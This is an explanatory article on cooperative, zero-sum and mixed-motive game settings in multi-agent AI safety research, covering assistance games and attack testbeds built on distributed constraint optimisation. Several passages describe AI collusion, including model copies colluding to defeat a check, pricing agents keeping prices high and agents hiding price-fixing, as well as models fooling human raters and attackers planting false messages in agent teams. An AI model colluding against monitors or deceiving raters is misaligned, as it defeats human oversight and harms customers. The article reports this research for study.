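# Cooperative and General-Sum Settings in Multi-Agent AI Safety Research

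## Cooperative, zero-sum and general-sum problems

In multi-agent AI safety research, a cooperative setting is one in which every agent has exactly the same objective. In a general-sum setting, the agents' objectives can relate in any way, so they may agree, conflict or do some of each. The terms come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several parties do. The choice of setting matters to safety researchers because it limits which failures an experiment can contain. For example, two agents with the same objective can still get in each other's way, but they have nothing to bargain over and no reason to threaten each other.

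An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue an objective, such as a warehouse robot or a language model with access to its user's calendar. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can go wrong, uses "principal" in this sense. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent, judged by that agent's own objective. It need not be money, and if the objective includes the welfare of others, the payoff already counts that welfare.

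In its simplest form a game consists of a list of agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. All agents choose at once, and the game ends. Game theorists write uᵢ(a) for the payoff to agent i when the agents' joint choice is a. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial and reward), defines the classes as follows:

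- A game is cooperative, or common-payoff, when uᵢ(a) = uⱼ(a) for every pair of agents i and j and every joint choice a.
- It is zero-sum when the agents' payoffs add up to zero at every joint choice. With two agents this means u₂ = −u₁.
- It is general-sum when no restriction applies.

Other authors call the cooperative class team games, identical-interest games or common-interest games.

### Three small games

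Two agents with two actions each are enough to show the differences. In the tables below, one agent picks the row and the other picks the column, and each cell lists the row agent's payoff first.

The first is a pure coordination game. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham illustrate it in their game theory course with two drivers who must each choose a side of the road.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
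| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two numbers in every cell are equal, so the game is cooperative. Game theorists predict what the drivers might settle on by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. (Left, Left) is an equilibrium because a driver who switches to the right drops from 1 to 0, and (Right, Right) is one for the same reason. The other two cells are not equilibria, since either driver could gain 1 by switching. In a third equilibrium, each driver picks a side by tossing a coin. Either side then earns a driver ½ on average, so neither driver can gain by changing plan. Both drivers earn half as much in this equilibrium as in the other two, even though they have no conflict of interest.

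A second idea, the Pareto frontier, does not depend on who might deviate. An outcome lies on the frontier when no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another. In the driving game, the frontier consists of the two outcomes in which the drivers agree. In any cooperative game, it contains only the outcomes with the highest common payoff, because moving to one of these from any lower outcome benefits every agent.

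Matching pennies is the standard zero-sum example. Each agent shows one side of a coin. The row agent wins if the sides match and the column agent wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell the loser could have won by showing the other side, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium has both agents choosing at random with equal probability, which gives each an average payoff of zero. Whatever one agent gains the other loses, so every cell lies on the Pareto frontier and the agents cannot both gain by cooperating.

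The third game is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Garrido-Merchán uses. C stands for "cooperate" and D for "defect". For example, C could mean keeping to a fishing quota on a shared lake, and D could mean exceeding it.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column agent plays C, the row agent earns 3 from C and 5 from D. If the column agent plays D, the row agent earns 0 from C and 1 from D. Defection earns more in both cases, and by symmetry the same is true for the column agent. The only equilibrium is therefore (D, D), where each earns 1, although both would earn 3 at (C, C). (D, D) is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not on the Pareto frontier. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of result "conflict", meaning an outcome below the frontier in a game where interests partly overlap, and they apply the term to overfished lakes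 as well as wars.

The Pareto frontier of the prisoner's dilemma contains three cells with very different payoffs. At (C, D), for example, the row agent gets nothing and the column agent gets 5, but no other cell raises the row agent's payoff without lowering the column agent's. Ranking the three cells requires a welfare function, which is a rule that turns the two payoffs into one score, and different welfare functions give different rankings. According to the lecture slides *Multiagent Learning I*, when all agents have a common reward, solving the game is like solving a decision problem for a single agent. When rewards differ, the slides list several competing answers to what the agents' behaviour should optimise, including Nash equilibrium, Pareto optimality, social welfare and fairness.

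Garrido-Merchán goes further and calls the common-payoff case the only one in which the word "optimal" is unambiguous. That is slightly too strong, because two-player zero-sum games also have a definite value. But that value is what each side can guarantee against a hostile opponent, not an outcome that both sides regard as best.

### Equilibrium without conflict can still be poor

Agents in a cooperative game share the same payoff but may still fail to reach the best outcome. Garrido-Merchán proves that the best joint plan in such a game is always a Nash equilibrium. If one agent could gain by leaving the plan, everyone's payoff would rise, so the plan would not have been the best. But a Nash equilibrium is not always the best joint plan. For example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both earn K if both choose 1, both earn nothing if both choose 0, and both lose P if their choices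 differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because if one agent switches to 1 alone, both lose P. K can be arbitrarily large, so the gap between a poor equilibrium and the best outcome has no upper limit.

Failures among agents with the same objective are usually called miscoordination. In a small demonstration, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both. The fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the base models. The result shows that two agents can block an emergency vehicle even when each follows a good convention. It doesn't estimate how often such clashes would happen in traffic, because the experimenters trained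 the incompatible habits into the models.

### How the classes overlap

General-sum games have no restriction on their payoffs, so they include every cooperative game and every zero-sum game. When authors contrast "cooperative" with "general-sum", most use "general-sum" to mean mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests partly overlap and partly conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Hammond and colleagues treat "mixed-motive" and "general-sum" as labels for one class, and Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, note that researchers often call the mixed setting the general-sum framework. Under the literal definition, the driving game is also general-sum, although it has no mixed motives.

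The zero in "zero-sum" is only a convention. If two agents divide ten units between them, their payoffs always add up to ten, and subtracting five from each makes the game zero-sum without changing how either should play. Jackson and colleagues therefore consider "constant-sum" the more proper name. With three or more agents, a zero-sum game is not necessarily one of pure conflict. Suppose two agents can each take one unit from a third, for payoffs of 1, 1 and −2. The total is zero, but the first two have a reason to work together. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that pure conflict occurs almost only in two-player games, because a third player usually gives some pair a chance to cooperate against the remaining one.

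Pure conflict is unusual even among two-player games. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of games with two agents and two actions each, which distinguishes games only by the order in which each agent ranks the four outcomes. In the great majority of the 144 distinct games, the agents have some interest in common. The classification covers possible games and does not measure how often each kind occurs among deployed AI systems, but Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is fairly rare in the real world as well.

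Authors also differ over how strictly to interpret "the same objective". Dafoe and colleagues say agents have pure common interest if, whenever one agent's payoff rises, the others' payoffs rise too. This is a weaker condition than equal payoffs, and the difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. For example, three outcomes might be worth 0, 1 and 10 to one agent and 0, 9 and 10 to another. Both agents rank the outcomes in the same order, but they would choose differently between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is worth 5 to each, so the first agent prefers it to a certain 1, while the second prefers a certain 9. Agents cannot disagree about risk in this way if their payoffs are equal, or if their payoffs differ only in scale and starting point, since such payoffs can be converted into equal ones without changing any preference.

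### Hard cases

Two agents who want the same prize do not share a goal if only one can win it. Hammond and colleagues therefore separate symmetric objectives from identical ones. Objectives are symmetric when the agents' situations mirror each other, as with two bidders for one painting. They are identical when the agents rank outcomes in the same way, as with two members of a team that wins the prize together or not at all. Comparing the agents' payoffs for a single outcome shows whether their objectives are identical. If the first bidder gets the painting, that bidder receives 1 and the other receives 0, so the game is not cooperative. If somebody always wins, the game is constant-sum. If the bidders can also ruin the painting while fighting over it, the game becomes mixed-motive, because both want to avoid that.

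Games between team-mates who also care about personal credit are harder to classify. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two players on the same side who both want to win the match, but would each also like to score the winning point. By the strict definition, any weight on personal credit makes the game mixed-motive, but whether it changes what the players do depends on the amount. Suppose a player can shoot with a 50% chance of scoring or pass to a team-mate who has a 60% chance. A goal is worth 10 to both players, and the scorer gets a bonus of c. For the player with the ball, shooting is then worth 5 + c/2 and passing is worth 6. If c is below 2, the player passes, as a selfless team-mate would. If c is above 2, the player shoots, and the team's chance of a goal falls from 60% to 50%.

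Hammond and colleagues therefore allow for objectives that are only approximately identical. Their example is two self-driving cars on the same road, where the harm of a collision far outweighs anything either could gain by risky overtaking. This is sensible for most purposes, but it depends on a judgement about which temptations will arise. The same player with the same small bonus would behave differently if the two chances of scoring were 59% and 60%.

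The class of a problem also depends on what each agent maximises, which the physical situation does not determine. Du and colleagues describe a variant of the cooperative setting in which every agent has its own, possibly private, reward, and the aim is to raise the average. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff is 3 at (C, C), 2.5 when only one agent defects, and 1 at (D, D). If both agents maximise this average, the game is cooperative, and C is the better choice whatever the other does. If each maximises its own reward, the dilemma returns. For AI agents, the class therefore depends largely on who sets the objectives. Hammond and colleagues expect common-interest settings to arise mostly where a single principal deploys several agents on one task. Agents that faithfully serve different principals will have conflicting objectives where their principals do.

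In a third hard case, agents share a goal but have different information. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two rescuers search for a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer receives a private signal that is correct 80% of the time and must enter a door without consulting the other. The team scores 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the other door. The team is also penalized if they split up.

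With a penalty of 20, acting on the signals scores −0.4 on average, so the rescuers do best to ignore them and always enter the same door, which averages 0. With a penalty of 2, acting on the signals is the best plan and averages 5.36. A planner who saw both signals and directed both rescuers would average 6 with either penalty. The rescuers fall short of this only because neither sees the other's signal. The game is cooperative in both versions, since both rescuers receive the same score in every outcome.

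Unequal information makes a small conflict of interest harder to contain, but it does not create one between agents whose payoffs are equal. Agents with identical payoffs gain nothing by misleading each other. Hammond and colleagues note that one of them can announce its intended action and the rest can follow, since the leader has no incentive to lie and the followers have none to deviate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of an online curriculum, suggests that unequal information can give an interaction mixed-motive characteristics when the agents' ultimate goals are almost fully aligned. An agent with private information can then exploit the small difference in interests by distorting what it reports, and the others may be unable to check. Agents that share a goal without knowing it may still guard against each other unnecessarily.

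### Many steps and partial information

Most tasks for AI agents last more than one round, and no agent sees everything. The standard model for many rounds is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces its roots to work by Lloyd Shapley in 1953 and Michael Littman in 1994. The world is in some state, each agent acts, and the joint action determines the agents' rewards and the probabilities of the next state. In a partially observable stochastic game, each agent also receives private observations and must act on its own history of them. Each agent still has its own reward function. If all the reward functions are the same, the model becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Garrido-Merchán treats the common-payoff partially observable stochastic game and the Dec-POMDP as one mathematical object under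 two names. The rescuers' problem is a Dec-POMDP with a single step.

As in the two-by-two tables, the classes therefore differ in whether the whole team shares one reward or each agent has its own, but finding the best plan is harder. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that planning for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents and a limited number of steps is complete for the complexity class NEXP. This means no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in its size, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. A shared reward gives "the best plan" a clear meaning, but computing that plan may be infeasible in a large problem.

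### Three uses of "cooperative" that mislead

Cooperative game theory studies coalitions whose members can make binding agreements, not cooperative games in the sense above. Its basic model, the coalitional game, assigns each group of agents the value it can secure by acting together. Suppose two agents earn 1 each alone and 4 as a pair. Since they can agree to join forces, the remaining problem is how they should divide the 4, over which their interests are directly opposed. The Shapley value gives each member the average of what it adds across all orders of joining, which here is 2 each. The driving game belongs to noncooperative game theory, where Jackson and colleagues place it, because each driver chooses independently and no contract binds them.

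Despite its name, the field of Cooperative AI works mainly on settings that are not fully cooperative. Dafoe and colleagues define it as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. This definition includes common-interest problems, but they consider the field's main focus to be "horizontal" coordination among several principals whose preferences all count. They call the relation between one person and one AI agent "vertical". If the agent is fully aligned with the person, the two have purely common interests, which Dafoe and colleagues regard as an edge case. The Cooperative AI Foundation is more explicit and describes the field as primarily focused on mixed-motive settings.

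The third confusion occurs within individual papers. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a testbed in which researchers attack agents built on language models while the agents carry out joint tasks, such as scheduling meetings. The paper's stated focus is on "cooperative and general-sum formulations", which is not false, since every cooperative game is a general-sum game. The problem it formalises is a distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP), a one-step cooperative problem in which each agent sets its own variables and the team's score is a sum of small functions of those variables. In the paper's definition, all the agents' policies are meant to maximise this same total. The problem may still look mixed-motive, because the agents have private preferences and each function carries the index of a particular agent. It could well become a mixed-motive game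 if each agent maximised only the functions with its own index.

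## Which settings safety researchers study, and their reasons

Safety researchers choose a setting partly by the kind of failure they want to study. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate, and by whether the agents' objectives are identical, partly overlapping or completely opposed. The result is a grid:

| | Identical objectives | Overlapping objectives | Opposed objectives |
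|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation wanted | Miscoordination | Conflict | Not applicable |
| Cooperation unwanted | Collusion | Collusion | Collusion |

Collusion fills the bottom row because Hammond and colleagues use the word for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In the usual example, two shops' pricing programs learn to keep prices high, so the shops gain and their customers lose. Agents with identical objectives can also collude. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work, and both copies have the objective of getting the work approved, they may cooperate perfectly and make the check worthless.

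The cell marked "not applicable" covers agents that someone wants to cooperate but whose objectives are completely opposed. Agents fail to cooperate only if they miss a joint gain, and no joint gain exists in a game of pure conflict such as matching pennies.

The grid covers agents that competently pursue their objectives. Hammond and colleagues deal separately with failures that come from incompetence or vulnerability, including attacks. An outsider who inserts a false message into a team's chat can do damage whatever the agents' objectives are, so researchers who study attacks can study the settings in any column.

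### Teams with one principal

The main practical reason to study cooperative settings is that one principal may want several agents to do one job. Hammond and colleagues give three motives for splitting up the work. Parts of the task may have to happen in different places at the same time, the problem might be too large for a single controller to solve, and the remaining agents can carry on if one breaks down. A developer can give two AI agents exactly the same objective, which two people rarely have. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, most present-day cases are teams run by a single principal, though the call gives no figures.

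The other reason is that a common payoff gives the team a better-defined optimum, so researchers can describe a failure by how far the team falls short of it.

The driving experiment described earlier is an example of failure without conflict, because neither driver had anything to gain from blocking an emergency vehicle. Pairs of models with clashing conventions still failed far more often than unspecialised pairs. In each run, the vehicle approached from behind on a simulated two-lane road. GPT-4 wrote the question-and-answer pairs that taught each GPT-3.5 model its national driving rules, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. Each driver model chose a move, such as changing to the right lane, based on GPT-4 Vision's description of the scene. A run failed if the two moves were incompatible and blocked the vehicle.

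GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Vision are old models by 2026 standards, so the result can't be applied to current models without a new test. Hammond and colleagues also warn that their simple set-up may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control. The baseline was a pair of models with no special training, rather than a pair trained on the same country's rules, so the fine-tuning itself could have caused some of the extra failures. Still, the specialised models often disagreed about which side to pull over to, which is what clashing conventions would produce.

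### Assistance games

An assistance game applies the cooperative setting to a person and a machine. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a Markov game in which a human and a robot receive identical payoffs, but only the human knows what the payoffs depend on. The unknown part is a parameter θ, which might describe the house that somebody wants to build. The game proceeds as follows:

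1. Chance picks a starting state and a value of θ. Both players know how likely each value was, but only the human sees the one chosen.
2. At each step both players see the state of the world and act. Each can see what the other did.
3. The actions and θ determine a reward R, which counts equally for both players, and the world moves to its next state.

The aim is to find the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward:

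J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, hₜ, rₜ; θ) ]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, hₜ and rₜ are the human's and the robot's actions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The robot must choose its actions from what it has seen, without knowing θ.

Because the human and the robot receive identical payoffs, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although neither is rewarded directly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that makes office supplies. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, in any mix, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

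Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that θ is above 0.5, estimate it as 0.75, the average of the remaining range, and make 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to the human, for a total of 47.84. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that the human has no strong preference and make 50 of each. The total is then 1 + 50 = 51. The human gives up 0.04 in the first round and gains 3.2 in the second.

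Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person who acts as though the robot did not exist is, in general, not following the best joint plan. This matters for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals by watching them, because the standard method assumes that the person is simply doing the task well. What an action reveals depends on what the person would have done with other preferences, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) includes this dependence in its model of the robot's beliefs. For example, making one paperclip and one staple signals near-indifference only because someone with a strong preference would have made two of a kind.

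Assistance games are also easier to solve than most cooperative problems with private information. In a general Dec-POMDP, each agent's whole history of observations may be private. In an assistance game only θ is private, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can convert the game into a planning problem for a single agent, whose hidden state consists only of the world state and θ. This avoids the doubly exponential computation of general Dec-POMDP methods, but the single-agent problem can still be very hard. The solution also assumes that the two players can agree on a joint plan before the human learns θ. If several plans are equally good, a real person and robot might follow different ones.

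For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in an environment based on the video game Minecraft. A human wants to build a particular house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players gain a point when either one places or removes a block correctly, and lose a point for a mistake.

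A standard learning algorithm, PPO, did badly. The shared reward also depended on what the human did, which made it a noisy guide to the assistant's own choices. Early in training most of the assistant's moves were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two parts of the problem. A neural network predicts the human's next actions and the rewards, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. The researchers tested both methods with a simulated human on houses that were not in the training set:

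| | Share of house completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated human alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With PPO assistant | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

In a separate study with real players, the AssistanceZero assistant also reduced the number of actions they needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on an accurate model of human behaviour. An assistant trained with a poor model could misread real people.

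Some safety researchers present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce responses that people rate highly. Such a model can get higher ratings by fooling the raters. In an assistance game, the assistant's payoff depends on what the person actually wants, so creating a false impression of success does not increase its payoff.

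That argument works only if the setting is cooperative, which the model assumes. Economists use principal–agent models for employees with their own desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast these employees with AI, whose misalignment they attribute entirely to its lack of information about the correct reward. If training produced a system with some other objective, the interaction would be mixed-motive, and the person could no longer count on the system trying to learn θ. An assistance game therefore describes how a machine should behave if it shares the person's objective but is uncertain what that objective is, and does not show that a given machine shares it.

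In the Minecraft experiments, the assistant couldn't see the plan of the house but the researchers could, so they were able to score every run exactly. With an ordinary user, no one has a record of θ to score against. Theorists can still define a standard, but applying it to a real person would require knowing what the person wanted. For example, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) uses "assistance regret", the shortfall from a fixed fraction of what the best joint policy would have earned with hindsight.

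The common payoff also disappears when the machine serves several people. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that tries to maximise the sum of several humans' payoffs after watching each of them choose between options. The humans are in a mixed-motive game with each other, even though the robot's only aim is to help them. Somebody who wants more influence over the result can exaggerate, for example by picking an option they like less to steer the robot. That person has to live with the worse option during the demonstration, and Fickinger and colleagues examine how far this discourages exaggeration.

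### Opposed and partly opposed interests

Zero-sum games attract researchers because success is easy to define and the mathematics is unusually convenient. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin can't be made to lose on average. Drivers choosing a side of the road have no such guarantee, because keeping left is safe only if the other driver does too. Dafoe and colleagues add that a computer can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time, and that the players can use strategies from different equilibria without harm. They suggest that this convenience may explain why machine learning researchers gave so much attention to games such as chess, Go and two-player poker. Safety researchers have a further reason to care about competition, since adversarial training and several proposals for supervising advanced AI rely on one system looking for another's mistakes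 and may fail if the two cooperate.

Researchers usually study mixed-motive settings because they consider them realistic. Hammond and colleagues write that agents' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed in the vast majority of real strategic interactions. The Cooperative AI Foundation says much the same of families, workplaces and sports teams. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of systems built from language models, also describes most realistic environments as mixed. These claims are not based on a sample of interactions, but they are plausible as descriptions of human life. They also apply to AI wherever agents serve principals who disagree, because aligning every agent with its own principal would not remove the disagreement.

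The claim is weaker as a description of today's AI systems. The funding call describes single-principal teams instead, and Hammond and colleagues themselves write that there are not yet large numbers of mixed-motive interactions involving AI. The case for studying these settings now rests mostly on a forecast that agents with different principals will interact more often.

Dafoe and colleagues give a reason for studying mixed-interest settings that does not depend on how common they are. Problems of trust and commitment arise only when interests differ, so researchers can't study them in a purely cooperative game, however realistic it is. Mixed interests do not by themselves make an experiment realistic, though. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) discusses a negotiation test with six agents and five issues, in which some agents are cooperative, some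 greedy and some saboteurs. It cautions that agents' behaviour depends heavily on context, so results from stylised games like this may not predict how the same agents behave once deployed.

One objection to this research is that developers could simply build friendly, altruistic agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that AI agents need not be selfish, and its curriculum describes current language models as accommodating and not very strategic. But it argues that customers will pay for agents that bargain well and resist exploitation.

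### Which problems will others solve?

When the Cooperative AI Foundation sets its funding priorities, it also considers whether the work is likely to be done anyway. It argues that commercial incentives are more likely to drive progress in fully cooperative settings, so a charity's money should go further on mixed-motive problems. Its *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* accordingly invites proposals on how to get self-interested agents with conflicting goals to cooperate. Its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* argues more generally that market forces will solve some multi-agent problems but not others.

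The Foundation cites no spending figures or case studies for this, but the incentive is clear. A company whose warehouse robots block each other loses money and can keep most of the benefit of fixing them. When two companies' agents get into a price war or exhaust a shared resource, neither company bears the whole cost or can fix the problem alone.

The argument is weaker for safety than for performance. A company will notice robots that collide every day, but it may underinvest in protection against an attack that has never happened, or that would mostly hurt its customers. The Foundation's claim is about getting agents to "perform well" in cooperative scenarios, which gives little reason to expect that companies will also fund research on how teams of agents behave when somebody tries to subvert them.

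Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, because agents with the same objective have good reason to use these skills to achieve it. Miscoordination should remain where agents can't communicate enough, for example because a decision must be made in a split second or the information is private. In conflict and collusion, by contrast, the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want, so greater skill may make things worse. Better negotiating skills can also make agents better at extortion, and better communication can help them hide a price-fixing agreement.

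Hammond and colleagues cite no data when they draw this contrast, and they qualify both parts of it, saying that miscoordination may still be dangerous in the near term and that capable AI could also reduce conflict by finding compromises or monitoring agreements. Their driving experiment does not test the claim, because it compares differently trained models of the same generation rather than weaker models with stronger ones.

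MultiAgentBench, a set of tests for teams of language models, comes a little closer. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini had the highest average task score among the models tested, which also included GPT-3.5 and Llama models. It also reports that adding agents could reduce performance. But a higher task score may only mean that each agent is better at its own part of the work. A proper test would give stronger and weaker models the same joint task, separate errors of coordination from errors of individual skill, and then repeat the comparison with conflicting objectives.

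### How often researchers use each setting

Nobody seems to have published a recent count of multi-agent benchmarks by type of setting. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) divides the benchmarks it covers into cooperative and competitive ones, and mentions some newer ones that combine the two. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes which environments support cooperative or mixed objectives. These classifications are useful for choosing a test, but they are little evidence of how much work goes into each kind.

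The closest thing to a count is from 2020, when Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent papers by the kind of interests the agents had. They then looked at which papers each field cited. Around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. The keywords were a rough guide, and citations show what researchers read and acknowledge rather than what they test. The figures also predate almost all work on language-model agents.

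More recent descriptions agree that cooperative settings are well supplied with benchmarks but disagree about competitive ones. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, write that benchmarks for multi-agent reinforcement learning have historically been either fully cooperative or strictly competitive, with less systematic coverage of mixed motives. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) gives a similar history. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls fully competitive benchmarks relatively underdeveloped and says that software libraries mainly support cooperative games. All three introduce work meant to fill the gap they describe, and none supports its description with a count.

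VS-Bench (2025), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, has three cooperative games, four competitive ones and three with mixed motives. Four of MultiAgentBench's six domains are joint tasks, such as writing a research proposal or coding together. The other two are bargaining over resources and Werewolf, a party game in which a hidden minority tries to deceive the rest. These selections reflect what the designers considered worth including and are not samples of the field, and neither benchmark is specifically about safety.

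A tally would also need a rule for environments that can change class. Each of Coopetition-Gym's 20 environments can reward agents for their own payoff alone, for a mixture of their own and others' payoffs, or for a fully cooperative objective. Pant and Yu trained the same 16 algorithms on every environment under all three rewards, so each environment would count as cooperative in some runs and mixed-motive in others.

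## How a shared objective makes damage measurable

When all the agents in a team should maximise the same function, called the joint objective, a researcher can measure an attack's damage as the number of points the team lost. An attack is a deliberate intervention, by an outsider or a team member, that serves an aim other than the joint objective. When agents have separate objectives, a false message can raise one agent's payoff and lower another's, so the researcher needs a welfare function before calling the result damage.

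### Distributed constraint optimisation problems

Terrarium, the testbed for attacks on teams of language models, uses distributed constraint optimisation problems (DCOPs). The model grew out of constraint satisfaction, in which a set of choices either obeys all the rules or fails. In a DCOP, some sets of choices are better than others. Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh (2016), in *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*, define a DCOP by five components:

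- a set of agents
- a set of variables, each standing for one decision, such as the time of a meeting
- a finite domain for each variable, which lists the values it can take
- an ownership map, which gives each variable to exactly one agent
- a set of local functions, each of which scores the values of a few variables

An assignment x gives every variable a value. The team's score is the sum of the local functions:

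F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₖ(x)

Each function depends on only some of the variables in x. Fioretto and colleagues treat the functions as costs and minimize their total, while the safety papers treat them as rewards and maximize it. Reversing the signs turns one version into the other.

In the standard model, each agent knows only the functions that involve its own variables and exchanges messages only with agents that share one of those functions. All the agents are trying to maximise F, but none of them has to see the whole of it.

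### A scheduling example

Suppose agents A, B and C each have to book slot 1 or slot 2. B shares equipment with A and also with C, so the team scores 6 points for each of these pairs whose slots differ. Slot 1 is the more convenient time, and adds 2 points if A takes it, 5 if B does and 2 if C does. The three agents can produce eight assignments:

| A | B | C | A and B differ | B and C differ | Slot 1 points | Total |
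|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best assignment is (2, 1, 2), with 17 points. Suppose the team has agreed on it, and an attacker then falsely tells A that slot 2 is no longer available. A moves to slot 1 and the others keep to the plan. The team gains 2 points for A's convenience but loses the 6 points for A and B, so the total falls to 13. If the attacker misleads C in the same way, the total falls to 9.

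Regret is the best attainable score minus the score obtained, so it is 4 when the attacker misleads A and 8 when the attacker misleads both A and C. Raw regret is hard to compare between tasks because their scores have different scales. Researchers therefore divide it by the gap between the best and worst possible scores, a step called min-max normalisation:

normalised regret = (F_max − F) / (F_max − F_min)

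Normalised regret is 0 for the best assignment and 1 for the worst. In the example, it is 4/17 (about 0.24) when only A is in the wrong slot and 8/17 (about 0.47) when both A and C are. The damage also depends on which agent receives the message. If the attacker misleads only B, the team ends up at (2, 2, 2) with no points and a normalised regret of 1. Misleading B alone does more than twice the damage of misleading both A and C, because B belongs to both pairs.

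*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for detecting collusion among language-model agents. It uses normalised regret to report how far a whole team falls short. The paper proves that colluding agents can never lower the shared objective by more than F_max − F_min, and that a group with enough control and a suitable aim can reach this limit. Attackers with less control may face a lower limit. In the example, an attacker who can mislead A and C but not B can't push the total below 9, so a regret of 8/17 is the most damage this attacker can do.

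Normalised regret also depends on how bad the worst outcome is. If (2, 2, 2) scored −83 instead of 0, the range would be 100 points. Misleading A would then produce a normalised regret of 0.04 instead of 0.24, although the team would lose the same 4 points. A researcher who compares normalised figures from different tasks therefore needs to know the worst outcome in each.

### Terrarium's written instructions and private information

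In a classical DCOP, agents receive their local functions as numbers. In the Terrarium paper, Nakamura and colleagues replace the numbers with text and call the result an instruction-augmented DCOP. The environment stores the true local functions, hidden from the agents, and a component called a renderer turns each agent's functions into written instructions for that agent, sometimes with a picture.

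Each agent may also have private information. The context c is random, and each agent sees only its own part of it. The team then looks for the policies that maximize the expected value of F(x; c). The definition also lists the people each agent serves. One agent can serve several people and one person can have several agents, but F is always the total for the whole team.

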